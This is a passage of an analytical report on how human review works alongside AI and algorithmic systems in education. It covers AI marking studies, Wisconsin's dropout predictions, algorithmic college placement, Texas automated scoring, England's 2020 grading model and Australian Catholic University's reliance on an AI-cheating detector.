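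This is sensible, but Yan's experiment supports it only partly, because the trainees had to commit to a complete answer before they saw the AI's. An educator who has noted only "good argument, thin evidence" hasn't chosen a mark, and may still anchor on the AI's suggestion of 68. Writing down a provisional mark as well would take a few seconds.

Graide, one of the tools in the pilots, learns from the comments an educator has already written, rather than using a large language model. It suggests those comments again for similar work, and the educator checks whether each one fits. That should keep the feedback close to the educator's own standards, though it could repeat an early mistake across a whole class.

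Jisc's findings come from group sessions, feedback forms and conversations. They are good evidence of the problems staff noticed, but they don't show how many errors parallel marking caught or how long it took.

### Second marking, by a person or by AI

In ordinary second marking, two people mark the same script without seeing each other's marks. If the marks differ by more than a set amount, the markers discuss the script or a third person decides. This catches slips and unusually harsh or generous markers, but it doubles the marking time, not counting the time spent settling disagreements. Markers often disagree. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two people used the same detailed criteria on 171 answers and gave exactly the same score only about 45% of the time.

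AI can do second marking more cheaply than a second human marker. A person marks every script, the AI marks it separately, and a person looks again where the two marks differ. This design would fit Ofqual's rule against AI as the sole marker, but it cannot catch an error that the person and the AI both make.

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) compares a teacher's marks with an AI's on a set of handwritten exams. AlGhamdi, who taught the computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia, marked the exams before Claude Opus 4.6 did. In a sample of 20 papers, 116 of 440 separate marks differed by at least half a mark. After looking again, AlGhamdi revised 11 of the human marks and 7 of the AI's, and left the other differing marks unchanged.

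By AlGhamdi's own judgement, the AI exposed more human errors than it made. But AlGhamdi knew which mark was the AI's when deciding which was wrong, and eight of the 11 revisions changed the human mark to match the AI's. Some of these revisions may still reflect anchoring on the AI's mark. A colleague who saw both marks without knowing which was the AI's could have settled the disagreements more fairly.

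Most disagreements don't reveal a mistake by the marker. AlGhamdi revised a human mark in about 9% of them. In *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026), a study of engineering coursework, human errors explained 7.5% of disagreements. At that rate, a department would examine about 13 disagreements for each human error it found. Simple oversights by the AI explained another 22.7%, and nearly half came from differences of interpretation, such as whether an answer had implicitly addressed the question.

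ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, suggests using large gaps between AI and human marks to select work for further human review. The workload depends on how large the gap must be. ai@cam's *AI in university assessment* found that AI put work in the same degree band as human markers only 35% to 63% of the time, depending on the university. Sending every disagreement about the band to another person would therefore mean reviewing 37% to 65% of the work again, though a more accurate model would reduce that share.

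Averaging the two marks avoids the extra reading, but teachers may prefer one of the original marks. *Human or AI?* showed teachers ten pieces of student work, each with a teaching assistant's score, an AI's score and a hybrid of the two, without saying which was which. Teachers most often preferred the assistant's score for six pieces, the AI's for four and the hybrid for none. Averaging also keeps half of the error if one marker has misread an answer.

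### Sending doubtful scripts to a person

The AI can also mark every script and pass only those with low confidence scores to human reviewers. As in the first section's example, the benefit depends on how well low confidence matches actual errors, and errors made with high confidence go uncorrected.

AlGhamdi's review of earlier studies shows that the saving in human marking can vary widely. On a calculus exam at ETH Zürich, GPT-5's marks explained 85% of the variation in the teaching assistants' marks. A strict confidence filter raised this to 95% but left about 70% of the items for people to mark. A system for handwritten engineering quizzes sent only about 17% for human review, and its marks differed from the lecturer's by about 8 points out of 100 on average. The two assessments are too different for a fair comparison, but they illustrate the choice between closer agreement with human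 markers and less human marking that an institution faces when it sets the threshold for review.

Rules that flag work for human review based on the consequences of an error can add to the reviewer's workload. AlGhamdi's system flagged 76.7% of 60 papers, mainly because it flagged any paper close to a grade boundary, where a small error can change the grade. The rule is reasonable, but it meant that AlGhamdi reviewed most of the class's papers.

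Having people review only the AI's fails can reduce the marking workload. When GPT-4 marked a thermodynamics exam, about 95% of the students it passed deserved to pass, but it passed only about half of the students who deserved to. A university could accept the passes and have people mark every fail. No student would then fail because of the AI alone, but about one in twenty of the AI's passes would be undeserved, and nobody would be likely to appeal against them.

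The AI's confidence is also an imperfect guide. In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), a study of marking for a physics Olympiad, some of the AI's confident marks differed from the official ones. The study recommends using confidence to decide which scripts examiners check first, and having an examiner check every mark before it becomes final. This is safer, but it loses most of the saving in examiners' work.

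### Dividing the cases between people and AI

The best evidence on whether a person reviewing a doubtful script should see the AI's mark comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists.

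The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their answers towards the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI's predictions were confident that a condition was absent, and fell when the predictions were uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, helped them.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines two pieces of evidence:

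final log-odds = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading).

Log-odds are a way of writing a probability so that independent pieces of evidence can be added together. An ideal reasoner would give full weight to her own reading (*d* = 1) and to only what the AI adds to it (*b* = 1). The estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Underweighting the AI could not by itself have made them worse, since even a small step in the right direction helps. They did worse because they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, when both came from the same X-ray.

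A marker could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a marker is inclined to give a high mark to an essay that is fluent but says little, and takes the AI's high mark as confirmation. If the AI's mark was also due to the fluent prose, it adds almost no evidence that the essay is good.

Because of these mistakes, the best arrangement in the radiology study gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction, and few to a radiologist with AI help. For one common finding, the most accurate division of cases led to fewer serious errors than when radiologists worked alone, and saved about $4.90 of the roughly $10 that a radiologist's time cost per patient.

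A later experiment on fact-checking had partly similar results. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people. Showing those people the AI's assessment made no detectable difference. But when people had to decide every case, they did significantly better with the assessment than without it. This second finding matters for exam boards that are not allowed to let AI mark alone, because they cannot divide the cases. Involving people also helped less as the AI improved. With GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o, the best division was estimated to be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

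The radiology result suggests that AI should mark the exam scripts it handles reliably, and that people should mark the rest without seeing the AI's marks. Texas already does roughly this with its state tests. An exam board would need to check the two conditions this argument depends on, which are that the AI's confidence predicts its errors in that particular subject and that people mark the doubtful scripts better than the AI does. Radiologists had the patient's clinical history, but an examiner marking an anonymous script has only the information the AI has. If a script is doubtful because competent examiners disagree about it, sending it to one of them replaces the AI's uncertain mark with a person's equally uncertain one.

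The argument for a human decision is stronger in misconduct cases, where a person can talk to the student and look at drafts, though it would be better to do this before opening the detection report. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their radiology result may not apply to generative AI, which can also give reasons and draft comments. A marker may find a note that the student has misread the question more useful than a probability alone, because she can check the note against the script.

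### Marking a sample

In a sampling check, people mark a random selection of scripts and compare their marks with the AI's to look for systematic faults, such as harsh marking or a question the AI misinterprets. They can then correct all the marks together. The check costs little, but it leaves most individual errors in place.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an economics experiment in which AI scored participants' work and two people re-marked 117 responses, about 10% of the total. The AI's scores correlated at about 0.95 with the average of the two people's scores. The correlation can be high even when the AI marks uniformly harshly, as Opus 5.5 did with student projects, so a school should also compare the average scores. A small sample can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects 1% of responses, a random sample of 117 has about a 31% chance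 of including none of them.

People can also mark a sample of answers first to set the standard for the AI. Heinrich, Baily and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, did this in randomised trials in four undergraduate classes. For each question, the instructor marked about ten randomly chosen answers and wrote feedback on them. GPT-4 received those examples with the marking criteria and marked the rest. The AI marked 88% of the 3,080 answers, which came from 271 students. Any student could ask for a human to re-mark an answer, but the new mark could be lower.

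The instructor marked a random selection of answers, so these should have been similar in quality to the ones the AI marked. Heinrich and colleagues compared how well each answer's mark fitted the student's performance on other questions, and found no significant difference overall between AI and human marking. The AI's marks fitted less well in two classes and better in another. Students asked for a re-mark of only 1.4% of answers, and slightly more often when a person had marked them. The only request that mattered resulted from an instructor's error in copying the AI's output into the course website.

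These results are encouraging about the marking but provide little evidence about the safeguards. A low rate of complaints could mean that the marks were accurate or that students rarely contest marks, as Heinrich and colleagues acknowledge. No student complained of getting too many marks, so the complaints did not reveal any errors of that kind. The trials also did not measure how many errors the instructors caught, because instructors did not systematically re-mark the answers the AI had marked. The design does direct the instructor's effort to the ten examples, where a badly chosen standard would affect the whole class's marks.

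### Training and warnings

The simplest way to try to reduce over-reliance on AI is to tell people that it makes mistakes. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested this with 36 pupils in their last year of school in Estonia. Roughly half spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The others read only a short introduction. All the pupils then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested answers, four of which were wrong.

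| | Read the full text | Read the introduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected a right answer | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The small drop in wrong answers accepted was not statistically significant, but the rise in right answers rejected was. The text seems to have made pupils more suspicious without making them better at telling good answers from bad. With only 36 pupils, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so extra time didn't clearly help either.

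Warnings can backfire with adults too. In an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*.

Other results are more encouraging. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. They also cite a 2021 experiment in which people relied less on wrong advice after reading that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils worked with a chatbot on a science task, at least in the short term. It taught practical habits, such as questioning an answer, as well as facts about AI.

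Specific information may therefore work better than general caution, though these studies differ too much to prove it. AlGhamdi found that Claude repeatedly gave credit for keywords without understanding, misread crossed-out choices and misinterpreted hand-drawn diagrams. A marker who knows this can look for those errors and leave the rest alone. But detailed information was not enough for the radiologists, who saw 50 examples of the AI's output and figures on its accuracy before they started and still used its predictions badly.

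### Where the saved time goes

To compare the staff time each design takes, suppose a department has 300 scripts that take 10 minutes each to mark, and that comparing a finished mark with the AI's takes another 2 minutes.

| Procedure | Staff hours |
| --- | --- |
| One person marks every script, without AI | 50 |
| Two people mark every script | 100 |
| One person marks every script, then compares with the AI | 60 |
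| One person marks every script, and another re-marks the 20% where the AI disagrees | 60 |
| AI marks, and a person re-marks the doubtful 70% | 35 |
| AI marks, and a person re-marks the doubtful 17% | 8.5 |
| AI marks, and a person spends 2 minutes checking each script | 10 |
| AI marks, and a person re-marks a random 10% | 5 |

Independent-first review takes longer than marking without AI, so any benefit has to come from better marks or feedback. The two-minute check saves 40 hours, but two minutes isn't long enough to read a script that takes ten minutes to mark. The reviewer would mostly check whether the AI's mark looked plausible, which is the habit that worried Jisc.

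Some estimates of time saved leave out the time needed to find the AI's errors. *Pensieve Grader* (2025), a description of a marking tool by its makers, puts the saving at 40% to 80%. This assumes that instructors review every answer the AI is unsure about and correct the roughly 5% of confident marks that may be wrong. If the AI is confident about 600 of 1,000 answers and wrong about 30 of those, the formula counts 570 answers as time saved, as if the instructor knew which 30 to check. In practice, she would have to read all 600 to find every error, which would save no time. If she read only a few, most of the errors would remain.

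Careful reviewers also change much of what the AI produces. In the trial of another tool, *CoGrader* (2025), instructors altered about 64% of the AI's scores and comments on one set of criteria. This shows that they engaged with the AI's output, but not whether their changes were right. An instructor who rewrites most of a draft also saves little work. The Michigan teaching assistants spent as long on each essay with FeedbackWriter as without it.

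Time savings are more plausible when much of the work is searching for evidence. In Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues' *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* (2026), assessors marked trainee teachers' portfolios, which usually take three to four hours each. The AI had to cite evidence from the portfolio for every comment, so assessors could go straight to the relevant page. They worked faster and reported less strain with the AI. But there were only six assessors, and they marked different portfolios with and without it, so the study cannot show how much of the difference the AI caused.

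Tom Moule, who works on AI at Jisc, no longer presents the pilots mainly as a way to save time. He told Times Higher Education that AI may instead let academics give richer and faster feedback for the same effort (*Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds*, 2026). That aim is reasonable, but a university can't pursue it if it has already cut its marking hours to pay for the software.

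Participants in the pilots told Jisc that setting up the tools also takes time. A large course can spread that time over hundreds of scripts, but a teacher with 30 students who spends five hours learning the software and rewriting the marking criteria has used ten minutes per script, as long as marking would have taken in the example above.

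## Studies of algorithms in routine use in schools and universities

When a school or university uses an algorithm routinely, its records can show what later happened to students, which short experiments on marking cannot. But the records rarely show what staff did after receiving the algorithm's output, so when graduation rates rise or stay flat, it is hard to separate the effect of the software from that of the people using it.

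### Wisconsin's drop-out predictions

Researchers have studied Wisconsin's early-warning system more thoroughly than most. Twice a year, schools received a list of their students, each labelled green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). School counsellors mainly used the predictions to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The state recommended starting with students labelled red but did not require it.

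Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the predictions made in eighth grade with what later happened to about 215,000 students:

| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | 83% | nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| High risk | 11% | under 70% |

The system was fairly accurate. Given one student who graduated on time and one who did not, it would have ranked them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Few students in the low-risk (green) group failed to graduate on time, but the group was so large that, on these rates, it included roughly a third of all the students who did not. A counsellor who looked only at the red and yellow names would have missed them.

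The same score also corresponded to different chances of graduating on time for White and non-White students. White students with a score of about 35 and non-White students with a score of about 60 both had a roughly 80% chance. A counsellor who worked up the list from the lowest score would have reached the White students first, although both groups were at equal risk. She could have corrected for this only if she knew about it. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether the difference had widened the gaps in graduation rates.

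### Whether a red label helped

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just either side of a cut-off, to test whether the labels helped students. A student's label changed from yellow to red when the score, plus a small allowance for error, fell below 78.5. Students just below the cut-off were almost identical to those just above it, except for the label. If a red label led staff to help, the students just below should have graduated more often.

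Among students with scores near the line between yellow and red, a red label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6. For a yellow label instead of a green one, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The data are therefore consistent with no effect and also with a large one, since five points is about the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. Only 1,888 students had scores close enough to the line between yellow and red to be included in the first estimate.

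The analysis covered only districts that logged on at least once a year, so schools that ignored the system entirely do not explain the uncertain result. However, a login does not show whether anyone helped a student, only that somebody opened the list. The method also provides little evidence about students far from the line, and none about how Wisconsin would have done with no system.

### How an accurate prediction can fail to help

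A prediction helps a student only if somebody acts on it and the action works. The number of extra graduates is

students flagged × share who would otherwise not graduate × share whom staff help × share of those for whom the help works.

Suppose a district flags 110 students, 30% of whom would otherwise not graduate. Staff support half of the flagged students, and the support works for one in ten of those who would otherwise not graduate. The district gains one or two graduates. A much more accurate algorithm, with 60% of flagged students otherwise not graduating, would raise the gain to about three, as would support that worked twice as often. If the support never works, the district gains no graduates, however accurate the algorithm is.

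Wisconsin offered training and online materials, but Perdomo and colleagues think schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to effectively help students labelled red. This is plausible, but they could not test it because nobody had systematically recorded what schools did.

Counsellors may also have learned little they could use from the predictions. In Wisconsin, a student's chance of graduating depends heavily on the school and district, and five schools account for 10% of the state's drop-outs. Among students in the same school environment, test scores and the other individual data were only weakly related to graduation. Much of the system's accuracy may therefore have come from differences between schools, which don't help a counsellor choose between students in one school. Perdomo and colleagues calculate that the state could have targeted help just as well using only data on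 schools and districts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would also be easier to act on. Targeting help this way would move the main decision from the counsellor to the state officials who distribute money and staff. The finding depends on how segregated Wisconsin is, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to places such as New York City.

Randomised trials avoid some of these difficulties because they compare schools that have a whole early-warning programme with schools that don't. Perdomo and colleagues summarise two. In 2014, the US Department of Education ran a trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students, in which about half the schools were randomly chosen to adopt an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education*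 (2023) reports that the programme also reduced course failure. The schools had considerable trouble implementing the system, and a year is too short to measure graduation. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Early-warning systems probably do some good when schools use them, but there is no solid evidence yet that they raise graduation rates.

### Placing college students by algorithm

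An algorithm is more likely to help when its output leads directly to a decision. Most US colleges use a test to decide whether a new student can start college-level maths and English or must first take a remedial course, which costs tuition but earns no credit towards a degree. In *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024) randomly assigned 12,526 students at seven community colleges in New York State to be placed either by test score alone or by an algorithm. The algorithm predicted each student's chance of passing the college-level course, usually from the test score, high-school grades and rank, type of diploma and years since leaving school.

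The algorithm changed a lot of placements:

| | Maths | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moved up to a higher-level course | 15% | 49% |
| Moved down to a lower-level course | 8% | 6% |
| Rise in first-term enrolment in the college-level course | 2.6 points | 13.6 points |

Enrolment in college-level courses rose much less than placement into them, because not all students who were allowed to take a course did so. On average, students placed by the algorithm attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits and earned 0.56 more college credits, or about one extra three-credit course for every five students. Pass rates in the college-level courses did not fall.

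Some of this gain came from sending fewer students to remedial courses. Bergman and colleagues estimate that only about 10% of students benefit from remedial maths and 6% from remedial English, so a college could probably have helped many students just by lowering the pass mark on its old test. But the algorithm also sorted students better. Students whom only the algorithm would have placed in college-level maths passed it 10 percentage points more often than those whom only the test would have placed there, and the difference in English was 12 points.

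Staff made the policy and left individual placements to the algorithm. Administrators at each college supplied past records and asked for an algorithm built for their own students. They also chose the cut point, the predicted chance of passing below which a student had to take the remedial course, and set it to keep pass rates steady. This choice mattered because a higher cut point would have sent more students to the remedial course on the same predictions. The colleges needed placements quickly, which left little time to review individual cases.

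The trial compared the algorithm with a cruder rule. It shows that leaving individual placements to a formula can be an improvement over using another formula, but not whether an adviser who met each student would have done better than either. The algorithm increased college-level placement in every group of students that Bergman and colleagues examined, although the rise in maths was smaller for Hispanic students than for White students. It saved students an average of $150 each. The colleges paid an extra $140 per student in the first year, much of it for typing in high-school transcripts by hand, and an estimated $40 per student to keep the system running.

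### How often people and the Texas engine disagree

Texas brought in automated scoring to reduce the number of human scorers it needed. It hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The state's report on spring 2024 is unusually informative about human review because people scored 28% of the answers without seeing the engine's score. The report's figures come from Cambium, which runs the engine and did the analysis for the Texas Education Agency.

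For short answers, worth one or two points, the average rates of exact agreement across 16 questions were:

| Answers | Two people | Engine and final human score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low engine confidence | 78.9% | 72.5% |

The comparison slightly favours the engine. The final human score sometimes comes from an expert who has settled a disagreement, so it is more reliable than the single human scores in the left-hand column. Even so, the engine seems to match people about as well as they match each other on a typical short answer.

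The low-confidence row shows that people in Texas disagreed more with each other on these answers, but the engine's agreement with them fell much further. The confidence value therefore identifies answers that the engine scores worse than people do, so it makes sense to send those to a person, even though people are less sure about them too. The state sent about 16% of answers to people, more than its 10% threshold suggests, because it reprogrammed the engine during the scoring period and reviewed any answer that either version scored with low confidence.

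Essays are harder for the engine to mark. Each gets a mark out of 6 for ideas and a mark out of 4 for conventions such as grammar. In the random sample, the engine gave the same mark as human markers between 49% and 61% of the time, depending on the question and the type of mark, and differed by two or more points on 7% to 13% of essays. For low-confidence essays, exact agreement fell to between 27% and 50%.

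Some of the human review changed almost nothing. When the engine flagged answers for having too many unfamiliar words, human scorers gave at least 97% of them a zero. The report suggests that the state could stop sending these answers to scorers, which would free them to review essays with unusual scores, where human marks varied widely. Few institutions publish enough to show which of their checks are worth the time.

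### What the Texas rescores add

Menchaca (2026) reported in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that schools' requests to rescore reading tests rose from 21,620 in 2025 to 64,489 in 2026. Human scorers raised more than 13,300 of the scores submitted in 2026, or about 21%. The raised scores made up under half a percent of all tests taken. A computer had originally assigned 58% of them, and people had assigned the other 42%.

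That split is surprising if the engine is the main problem. People give the first score to only about a quarter of the answers, so their scores were over-represented among those that went up. This does not prove that people mark worse than the engine, because they receive the most doubtful answers. But it supports the agency's argument that much of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of marking writing, whoever does it.

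The share of rescores that go up depends heavily on which tests a district sends. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) gives results for three districts near San Antonio:

| District | Tests sent | Tests raised or changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Northside | 60 | 3 (5%) |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City | 597 | 144 (24%) |
| Somerset | 4 | 3 (75%) |

By then the state had also begun to rescore some essays without waiting for a request. Since the 2025–26 school year, people have rescored the essay of any student whose total falls within one point of the next performance level. In Northside, this affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8. The trigger is sensible because one point matters most to these students, and their parents do not have to know about rescoring or risk $50 to get it. But it covers students who narrowly missed a level and not those who narrowly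 reached one, so it will mostly find marks that were too low.

Rescores can still point to a fault that doesn't show up in statewide averages. In 2025, scores rose on 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas submitted, and by four or more points out of 10 on nearly 40% of them, according to The Dallas Morning News. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted, compared with 28% for all grades. Districts may have chosen their third-grade cases unusually well, but a four-point change is too large to dismiss as ordinary disagreement between markers. Researchers could check for a fault by comparing engine and human marks in that year's random sample of third-grade essays, which no district had selected.

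Texas will replace the test starting in the 2027–28 school year, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so its records will soon describe a system that is no longer in use.

### An AI second reader at Virginia Tech

Virginia Tech scores admission essays using a human reader and an AI trained on past essays and the university's scoring criteria, according to Fortune (2025). Each applicant writes four short essays. The university stresses that the AI only confirms the human reader's score.

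A two-point gap in scores now brings in another person. Virginia Tech explains that when two people read each essay, it called in a third only if their scores differed by more than four points. The stricter threshold is a reasonable precaution with a new system, although it saves readers less time.

To judge how well this works, outsiders would need to know how often the gap exceeds two points and whether the extra reader usually sides with the person or the AI. The AI is mostly adding work if the extra reader nearly always agrees with the first person, but it is catching tired readers' mistakes if the extra reader often agrees with the AI. The evidence would be stronger if the extra reader did not know either score. Even then, the essay is only one part of the admission decision.

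### AI judges beside teachers at No More Marking

No More Marking uses people and AI in a different way, called comparative judgement. A judge sees two pieces of writing and decides which is better, and a statistical model turns many such decisions into a score for each piece. The company first asked language models to mark one essay at a time against written criteria. It gave this up because the models made large errors that it could not explain, even when their overall results looked good, as it describes in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*

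Schools using No More Marking choose the mix of AI and human judges, and the company recommends 90% AI and 10% human. The company's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes one assessment in which teachers made 133,983 decisions on about 70,000 pieces of writing from pupils in Years 7 to 9 at 177 UK secondary schools. Each decision covers two pieces, so teachers looked at each piece nearly four times on average. Under the recommended mix, they would look at each piece twice.

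There is no trigger for review, because every piece gets some human attention. No More Marking points out that two human readings are more than most schoolwork gets. But a teacher spends only 27 to 34 seconds comparing two pieces and making a decision. That may be enough to tell which is better, but it is much less time than it takes to mark one essay properly.

The teacher also has less control than the two readings suggest. If two human readings make up 10% of the total, the AI has read the piece about 18 times, so her opinion can barely move the score. She can flag a problem with the piece, though, and this probably protects a pupil better than her vote does. For example, she might notice that a transcription error has garbled an essay when all 18 AI readings have missed it.

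Schools Week reports that in an early trial with 5,251 Year 7 pupils, the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions, while teachers in the company's previous Year 7 assessment had agreed with each other 87% of the time. The company now puts the AI's agreement rate at 82% to 83%. Research Schools Network reports 77% for a history assessment. Two judges choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs, so these rates are not comparable with those from Texas. Every disagreement also counts equally in these rates, although choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal essays does little harm and preferring a very weak essay to a strong one is a serious mistake.

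All of these figures originally come from No More Marking, which sells the service. They show that its AI usually makes the same choice as a teacher, but they do not measure whether pupils learn more or whether teachers use the hours they save well.

### Why the records rarely show overrides

None of these systems produces a simple list of the cases in which a person overruled the algorithm and whether that person was right. An early-warning score often gives staff nothing to overrule. A counsellor who studies a red label and decides that the student is fine leaves the same record as one who never opened the list. Texas hides the engine's mark from its human scorers, so its data show disagreement between two independent markers, not what markers do when they can see the computer's mark.

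Even a complete log of overrides would be hard to interpret, because acting on a prediction can change the outcome. If a counsellor ignores a green label and arranges tutoring for a student, who then graduates, the label looks correct and the override unnecessary, though the student may have graduated only because of the tutoring.

Colleges face a related difficulty, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. A college learns whether a student can pass college-level English only if it lets her take the course. When an adviser agrees with the algorithm that she needs a remedial course first, nobody finds out whether both were wrong. Bergman and colleagues could measure the problem's effect because random assignment had put students into courses that the old rule would have closed to them. It nearly doubled the error in predicting performance in English but made almost no difference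 in maths.

The same method could test human review. A college that lets advisers overrule its placement algorithm could randomly assign half of the students on whom they disagree to the adviser's choice and the rest to the algorithm's, then compare the credits each group earns. Seven colleges have already agreed to randomise placement to test an algorithm, and a test of advisers would be no more demanding for students.

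## Case reports of human review that worked or failed

When an algorithmic decision goes badly wrong, an inquiry or a journalist often finds out what the software produced, who could have overruled it, and what that person knew, details that routine records leave out. Their reports can't show how often human review fails, because nobody reports errors that go unnoticed.

### England's exam grades in 2020

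In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. For each subject, teachers instead sent the exam boards the grade they thought each student would most likely have got, and a ranking of the students. Ofqual developed a statistical model to make grades comparable across schools.

According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the model predicted a spread of grades for each school and subject from the school's past results, adjusted for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams. The boards then gave out those grades in the teachers' rank order. The grades teachers had proposed had no effect in groups of more than about 15 students, had partial weight in groups of six to about 15, and stood unchanged in groups of five or fewer.

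Suppose a school entered 20 students for A-level chemistry, and none of its students had got above a B in the previous three years. The best student would probably have got a B, even if her teacher had rightly proposed an A*.

Students received their A-level results on 13 August. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, or about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. About 65% of students had at least one grade lowered and none raised.

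Hardly anyone had checked individual grades before they were issued. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, found that the regulators expected appeals to deal with any problems. But students could not appeal directly. Their school could appeal if the exam board had used the wrong data, departed from the procedure or issued a result incorrectly, but not because a teacher believed the model had given a student the wrong grade.

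Ofqual knew about the problem beforehand. It told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that in July its staff had identified "a few thousand" outlying grades (Ofqual, 2025). At the end of July its chair, Roger Taylor, asked whether the model held back high achievers in low-performing schools, and learned that nobody had checked. On 31 July, 13 days before the results, analysts at Cambridge Assessment sent Ofqual criteria for finding students whose grades looked too harsh. Ofqual's board reluctantly concluded that it had no valid way to correct such grades in time and left them to appeals. It added one new ground for appeal, for schools whose 2020 students differed substantially from those in earlier years.

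A reviewer would have had a hard job, because there was no exam script to read, only schoolwork and the teacher's opinion. The Office for Statistics Regulation still thought that concerns about grades far below the teacher's prediction were foreseeable, and that quality checks should have explored such cases. That seems right. The exam boards planned to phone schools whose results looked odd, but only to offer support with an appeal.

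Scotland abandoned its own model on 11 August. That night the UK government announced that students in England could use a mock exam result in an appeal, before Ofqual had decided what counted as a valid mock. Ofqual published criteria on 15 August and then retracted them, as the chair of a House of Commons committee later noted. On 17 August, students learned that they would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. This in effect overrode the model for all students at once, and 97.8% of final A-level grades matched the teacher's.

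Replacing the model's grades with teachers' grades may well have replaced one set of errors with another. The share of grades at A or above rose by 12.9 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.4 under the model. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Because students didn't sit the exams, nobody can count how many grades either method got wrong.

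In a statement to MPs that September, Ofqual (2020) estimated that the problem with bright students in historically low-attaining schools had affected about 0.2% of grades. Taylor argued there that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, because students could not influence their grade by taking a test. Similar models failed in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which fits his view. But the regulators in those countries also did little to check individual results, so the four failures can't show whether careful review would have made a difference.

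### Misconduct cases at Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University used Turnitin's AI detector until March 2025. The detector gave staff a percentage that students could not see, according to the university's *Turnitin AI writing detection tool* (2023). Documents obtained by ABC News indicate that the university regularly relied on the report alone, against Turnitin's advice, RNZ (2025) reported. When one paramedic student asked for more evidence, he received a copy of his own assignment that was identical to the AI report but without the highlighting.

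NDTV's *Australian university caught using AI to wrongly accuse students of cheating* reports that students heard of the allegation at the end of the semester, which left them little time to respond, and that they had to prove their innocence. The university took much longer. Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025) describes a nursing student, Madeleine, who waited six months with "results withheld" on her transcript, which may have kept her from getting graduate jobs.

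According to internal documents, there were nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation.

That quarter is not the detector's error rate, because it covers every kind of referral and some of the cleared students may have used AI without leaving proof. Some innocent students will also have failed to clear themselves, since it is hard to prove that you wrote something. The dismissals show that investigators did reject allegations, but for students like Madeleine, a dismissal could come after the damage was done.

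The university had known about problems with the detector for more than a year before dropping it. Knowing that a tool is unreliable doesn't protect students unless the university also changes how much evidence it needs to open a case. UMSU, the student union at the University of Melbourne, describes a hearing there that lasted about five minutes. The student was asked one question, why the writing might have looked AI-generated, and was then told that the panel knew how unreliable the technology was. The university dropped the allegation the following week. This is one student's account, but if it is accurate, someone could have stopped the case before the hearing.

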